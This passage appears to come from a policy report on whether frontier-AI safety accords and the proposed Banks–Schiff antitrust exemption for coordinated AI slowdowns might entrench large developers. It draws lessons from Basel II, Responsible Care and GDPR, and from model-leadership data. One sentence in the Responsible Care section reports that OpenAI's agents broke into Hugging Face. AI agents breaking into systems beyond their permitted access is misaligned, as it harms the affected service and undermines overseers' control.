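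OpenAI has been less insistent than Anthropic on an antitrust exemption. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes Altman as saying the company needn't wait for one before it starts work on giving people confidence in frontier AI. Yet Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies, which its summary doesn't name, have asked Congress and regulators for a "broad" exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. Amodei asked only for a narrow one. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have questioned whether even a narrow exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

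### The Banks–Schiff bill

Congress already had a bill on the subject when Amodei wrote his first essay. Senators Jim Banks (Republican) and Adam Schiff (Democrat) introduced it on 23 July 2026. The House version went to the Judiciary Committee the same day, and by late August the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026) showed no further action on it.

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage. The bill itself, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), also covers weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that dangerously improves itself. It would exempt two activities from antitrust law.

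- Companies could exchange information or assistance to deal with these risks.
- Companies could agree to delay or limit the release, use or development of AI in order to reduce these risks, if they first sent the Justice Department a written notice.

The second exemption could cover much of what Amodei wants. It also goes further than a version that Representative Bob Latta offered in June. That version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have protected companies that exchanged information to coordinate a delay, while the July bill expressly protects the agreement to delay.

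The bill has safeguards. To rely on the exemption in court, a company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was its "exclusive purpose", with no more than an insubstantial part of its actions serving any other purpose. Leading developers would find this hard to prove, since a delay could also save them billions. Companies would also need internal controls to limit other uses of what they learned.

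But the companies only have to notify the Justice Department, not get its approval. The bill sets no waiting period and no maximum length for a delay, and the notice stays secret. The department could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies failed to prove their purpose or if the agreement was likely to increase the risks overall. If the companies proved their purpose, harm to competition wouldn't be enough for a court to stop the agreement.

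A summary of the same name from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), which lists Google among the bill's supporters, says that price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization would remain illegal. But the bill's clause ruling these out covers only information sharing. Price-fixing would still be illegal, because it isn't a way of delaying or limiting AI. Boycotts are a more realistic worry, because the bill doesn't restrict the exemption to companies limiting their own AI. Two leading developers and a cloud provider could agree to deny computing power to a start-up that planned to publish a powerful model's weights, and claim the exemption. They would have to prove that they weren't trying to eliminate a competitor, which should be difficult. But the start-up would first have to find out about the agreement and afford the lawsuit.

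Small developers could benefit from the exemption for sharing information. Just Security notes that no start-up belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and start-ups have fewer lawyers to check whether a conversation is legal. The bill would allow the leading developers to share their warnings with everyone but wouldn't require it. Congress could make the bill much safer for small developers by applying the ban on boycotts to joint delays, limiting the bill's coverage to the companies' own models, and ending each exemption after a fixed period, such as 90 days, unless the Justice Department renewed it.

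## What happened to competition under similar rules in other industries?

Nobody seems to have measured how an AI accord affects competition, so the best evidence comes from industries that have had similar rules for longer. In banking, an international accord helped large banks expand at the expense of small ones, mainly because it offered a discount that small banks couldn't afford to claim. A voluntary programme in the chemical industry attracted large firms but apparently didn't make them clean up faster. Europe's data-protection law pushed websites towards large suppliers, though much of the effect faded within months.

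### Basel and the banks' own risk models

The Basel accords are the closest parallel. A committee of central banks and bank supervisors writes them, and they have no legal force until countries turn them into law. They set how much capital a bank must have, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses before depositors lose anything.

The first accord, of 1988, sorted a bank's assets into a few categories with fixed risk weights. A loan to a company normally counted in full, and the minimum capital requirement was 8%, so a bank needed €800,000 of capital for a €10 million loan, whether the borrower was solid or shaky. Because shaky borrowers pay more interest, the rule rewarded riskier lending.

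Under Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, a bank could keep the fixed weights or use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. Supervisors had to approve each model before the bank could use it. A formula then converted the estimate into a capital requirement, and a lower estimate meant less capital.

Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Bank size and risk-taking under Basel II*, used a theoretical model to study how small banks fare when banks may choose to use their own risk models to set capital requirements. Building risk models has a fixed cost, so only large banks find it worthwhile. Large banks then need less capital and can compete harder for business. Small banks earn less on each loan as a result and, with less profit to lose, become willing to take more risk.

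In Hakenes and Schnabel's model, the damage comes from the choice between the two methods. If every bank used its own models, and these weren't too expensive, the new approach would be better than fixed requirements. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that small banks might even gain from it. Other theorists were less sure that large banks would expand. Feess and Hege (2004), in *The Basel II Accord*, concluded that banks with their own models would gain market share if they had plenty of capital or little to gain from taking risks.

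Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German banks using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, only 45 applied to use their own models, but those 45 made about half of the loans.

Supervisors approved the models gradually, so a firm could have loans from two of the 45 banks, one in a portfolio where the bank's estimate already determined its capital requirement and one in a portfolio still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29% lower where they determined the capital requirement. This reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5%, or €62,500 to €87,500 on a loan that would otherwise have needed €500,000 of capital.

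The banks probably knew that these loans were riskier than they reported, since they charged higher interest on them. The underestimates were also worst at banks that were short of capital. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

This wasn't necessarily fraud. When a bank moved an existing loan to the new system, its estimate for that loan hardly changed, but estimates were less accurate for loans made after the reform than for loans made just before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

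The 45 banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the others. This supports the first half of Hakenes and Schnabel's prediction, that large banks would gain, but it doesn't show whether small banks took more risks in response. The register leaves out smaller loans, which probably make up much of a small bank's business. The reform also coincided with the start of the financial crisis, which may have affected large and small banks differently.

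The third Basel accord kept the models but limited how much a bank can use them to reduce its capital requirement. In a later review of the research, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) recommend simpler rules such as the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and doesn't depend on the bank's own estimate of its risks. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a fixed test that every developer has to run in the same way.

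Like the 45 banks, frontier developers estimate the danger of their own products, and a low estimate saves them money. Developers have even more discretion under the Seoul commitments, because each company also chooses its own thresholds and no supervisor has to approve its methods. The review also found that banks have less discretion when their supervisors are more distant, which is a reason to be careful with evaluators who work inside a company, as Accenture's will at Anthropic.

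None of the international AI accords sets lighter requirements for large developers. The closest thing is the EU code of practice's exemption from outside evaluation for models as safe as one already assessed. A start-up releasing its first model has no assessed models to compare it with, unlike OpenAI, which has many.

A bank's saving also grows with every loan it makes, whereas a developer that avoids an outside test saves roughly the price of the test. So a similar loophole would probably shift less business in AI than it did in banking. It might be harder to detect, though. Firms default every year, so a supervisor can compare a bank's predictions with what happened, but nobody can check a developer's estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe in the same way.

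### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

During the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. One reason was the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so the failures of careless companies hurt careful ones too. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, which all its members had to join.

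The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but no targets for results. Its pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating how much. According to King and Lenox's 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year, and nobody from outside had to check. By the time of the study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

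King and Lenox compared members with non-members between 1987 and 1996, using a federal register in which factories report their toxic chemical emissions. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

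Larger and better-known firms were more likely to belong to the programme, as were firms that polluted more than others in their line of business. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members.

The study measures emissions, so it would miss improvements in emergency planning or workers' safety. It could also understate the programme's effect, because the codes asked members to help their suppliers and customers improve, and any non-member that became cleaner as a result would narrow the gap between the two groups. The industry as a whole did become cleaner, which Lenox attributed mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In response to the criticism, the trade association said it had since replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside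 verification.

King and Lenox didn't study market shares or prices, so their results can't show whether Responsible Care harmed small firms. But they do suggest how a voluntary accord might distort competition. Outsiders can't easily distinguish between members, and King and Lenox describe such a programme as a potential "smoke screen" for poor performers. Suppose two companies join, and one spends $5 million on cleaner equipment while the other only fills in the forms. If customers can't tell them apart, the second company gets the same reputation without spending the money and can charge less. Lenox (2004), *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists this as one of several standard problems with self-regulation, along with free riding by firms that stay out.

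Much of this applies to frontier AI. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, other developers also had to answer for the industry, and the leading companies have the most to lose from a bad collective reputation. The Paris Call likewise has no targets for results and no penalties. King and Lenox thought competition law partly explained why trade associations rarely punish their members, and the same law would make AI companies wary of jointly punishing one that broke its commitments.

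Only about a dozen AI developers are at or near the frontier, and a group that small can monitor its members more easily than an industry of 1,500 firms can. But King and Lenox could identify weak performers only because the law made factories report their emissions, and governments have no similar register for AI. If the repository promised in the Paris Call included every developer's results on the same tests, researchers could repeat the study with AI companies.

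Self-regulation can also work better when a regulator supports it. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's safety institute, which has twice given its assessment of a plant to the government regulator. The regulator ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

### Europe's data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied in the EU since 25 May 2018. It is binding, and companies that break it can be fined up to 4% of their worldwide turnover. It therefore can't show the effects of non-binding rules, but it does help test the claim that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms.

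A typical website relies on outside vendors to place its advertisements, count its visitors or host its videos. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) recorded which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. One week after enforcement began, the websites used 15% fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and the paper estimates that market concentration rose 17% as a result.

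Concentration can rise even while the largest vendor loses customers. Suppose websites use one large vendor 60 times and four small ones 10 times each. After the law, the large vendor falls to 57 and each small one to 7. Total use has fallen by 15%, but the large vendor's share has risen from 60% to 67%. A common measure of concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, rises from 0.40 to 0.48, about 19%.

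Johnson and colleagues found that the vendors that gained share were mainly those owned by Google and Facebook. In a presentation of their results, they suggested that large vendors may have more resources for compliance, or that websites may prefer them because their products are better. Under the second explanation, a website that has to cut its list of vendors keeps the ones it values most, so small vendors lose out even if compliance costs them nothing.

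Fear of fines seems to have been one reason websites dropped vendors. In a 2020 version of the study, Johnson and colleagues reported that websites facing greater penalties dropped more of them. But by the end of 2018 the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had disappeared, lasting only among advertising vendors, the category that regulators examined most closely. A study that ended in the summer of 2018 would have made the law look considerably worse for competition.

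The data show how many websites used each vendor, not what they paid, so a vendor that lost a hundred small customers but kept one large one might have lost little revenue. Because the period was short, something other than the law is unlikely to have caused the sudden drop in May, but the cause of the recovery is less certain.

A second study's findings are more alarming but less certain. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) analysed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of available apps and halved the number of new ones. They estimated that it would reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

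Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google had been cleaning up its store at the same time. In December 2017 it announced that it would remove apps that developers hadn't updated, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law applied. The study also had no control group. Apple's store would have been an obvious one, and its number of apps didn't change in the second quarter of 2018 and fell by only about 3% in the third.

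The objection is convincing about apps that disappeared. If the law had removed a third of Android apps, Apple's store should have lost a noticeable number too, although the comparison is imperfect because Apple charged developers $99 a year and so had fewer neglected apps to lose. The objection is less convincing about the fall in new apps. *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary from NBER, the American research organisation that published the study, reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. If Google had merely kept out junk, the number of successful new apps should have fallen much less. However, Google also changed how its store recommended apps in 2018, which could have affected which ones succeeded.

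The vendor study has a clearer lesson for frontier AI, which is that a rule can favour large suppliers by making customers more cautious. If a hospital could be fined because its AI supplier hadn't tested a model properly, it would probably choose OpenAI over a start-up it had never heard of, even if both had run the same tests.

The accords don't make customers liable for a developer's failures, so they shouldn't have this effect yet. The GDPR also applied to almost everyone who handled Europeans' data, from Google to hobbyist app makers, while California's SB 53 exempts small developers from its heaviest duties. The GDPR restricted the use of personal data, which was the core of many vendors' business, but a duty to test whether models can help someone make biological weapons doesn't restrict what most AI developers sell.

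### Who has led in AI since 2024?

Since GPT-4, the most capable AI models have tended to lead for less time, whereas one might expect longer leads if the accords had protected the market leaders. On Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Half of those models led for about seven weeks or less.

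These were the six longest leads.

| Model | Company | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o3-pro | OpenAI | 10 June 2025 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 61 |

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has "changed hands 17 times" since GPT-4. That count overstates the competition, because a company often overtakes itself. OpenAI led for 194 days without interruption because its o1 replaced its own o1-mini. It led again for 161 days, from June to November 2025, with three different models. The typical model in this period held the lead for seven weeks.

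Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a new lead, even one well within the margin of error. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 161.0 against 161.3 for the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro. Another half a point would have made it the eighteenth leading model, although nobody could have said with confidence that it was better.

Judging by the scores in Epoch's table, every model that took the lead from August 2025 to June 2026 came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, all of which signed the Seoul commitments. Fierce competition among these three companies is good for customers, but a rule could keep a fourth company out without slowing them.

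New developers have come closer, however. Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI released in July 2025, scored about 140 on the index. Its successor, Kimi K2.6, scored 151 nine months later. That was slightly above GPT-5, which had led the index in August 2025 with 150. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 in July 2025, the same as OpenAI's o3. In June 2026 Z.ai released a model that scored almost 153.

Of these three, xAI and Z.ai signed in Seoul and Moonshot didn't. This is some evidence that neither signing nor staying out has been a serious obstacle to entry. The evidence is weak because Epoch's table lists only released models, so it leaves out any start-up that gave up before releasing one, whether because of safety rules or the price of chips.

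A capability index doesn't measure market power. A company could lose the top position every few weeks and still keep its customers, because a customer such as a bank needs time to move its software to another model. Determining whether the market is becoming more concentrated would require figures for revenue, prices and customers, and most developers don't publish enough of these.

### Why the effect of an accord is hard to isolate

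Too much else changed after May 2024 to attribute these trends to an accord. Developers learned to train models that reason at length before they answer, investors put far more money into computing power, and the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese developers also published many of their models, which others could learn from. Each of these changes could easily have affected competition more than a promise to publish a safety framework.

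A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the commitments from the effects of other causes. Suppose small developers' share of the market had fallen from 20% to 15% in the two years after Seoul. The commitments might have caused the fall, but so might a rise in chip prices. The share might even have fallen to 10% without the commitments, in which case they would have helped small developers.

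Comparing signatories with non-signatories doesn't solve the problem, because companies chose whether to sign. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were ahead before they signed, so their later success is no evidence that signing helped them. The most capable developers that stayed out are Chinese, and the chip restrictions alone might explain why they are behind. King and Lenox faced the same difficulty with chemical firms, but they could follow about 1,500 of them. There are only a dozen frontier developers, so one unusually good model can change the result.

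Signing an accord also can't affect competition unless it changes what a company does. Many Seoul signatories missed the deadline for a safety framework, and a promise they hadn't kept is unlikely to have changed their market share. The Paris Call is only a few weeks old, so its effects can't yet be measured in market data.

Laws that result from the accords will be easier to study. For example, researchers could record which AI suppliers several thousand Australian businesses use before and after Australia's planned law takes effect, as Johnson and colleagues did with websites, and do the same in New Zealand for comparison. If Australian businesses then left small suppliers and New Zealand businesses didn't, the law would be the most likely cause. The researchers would have to keep recording for a year or two in case the effect fades.
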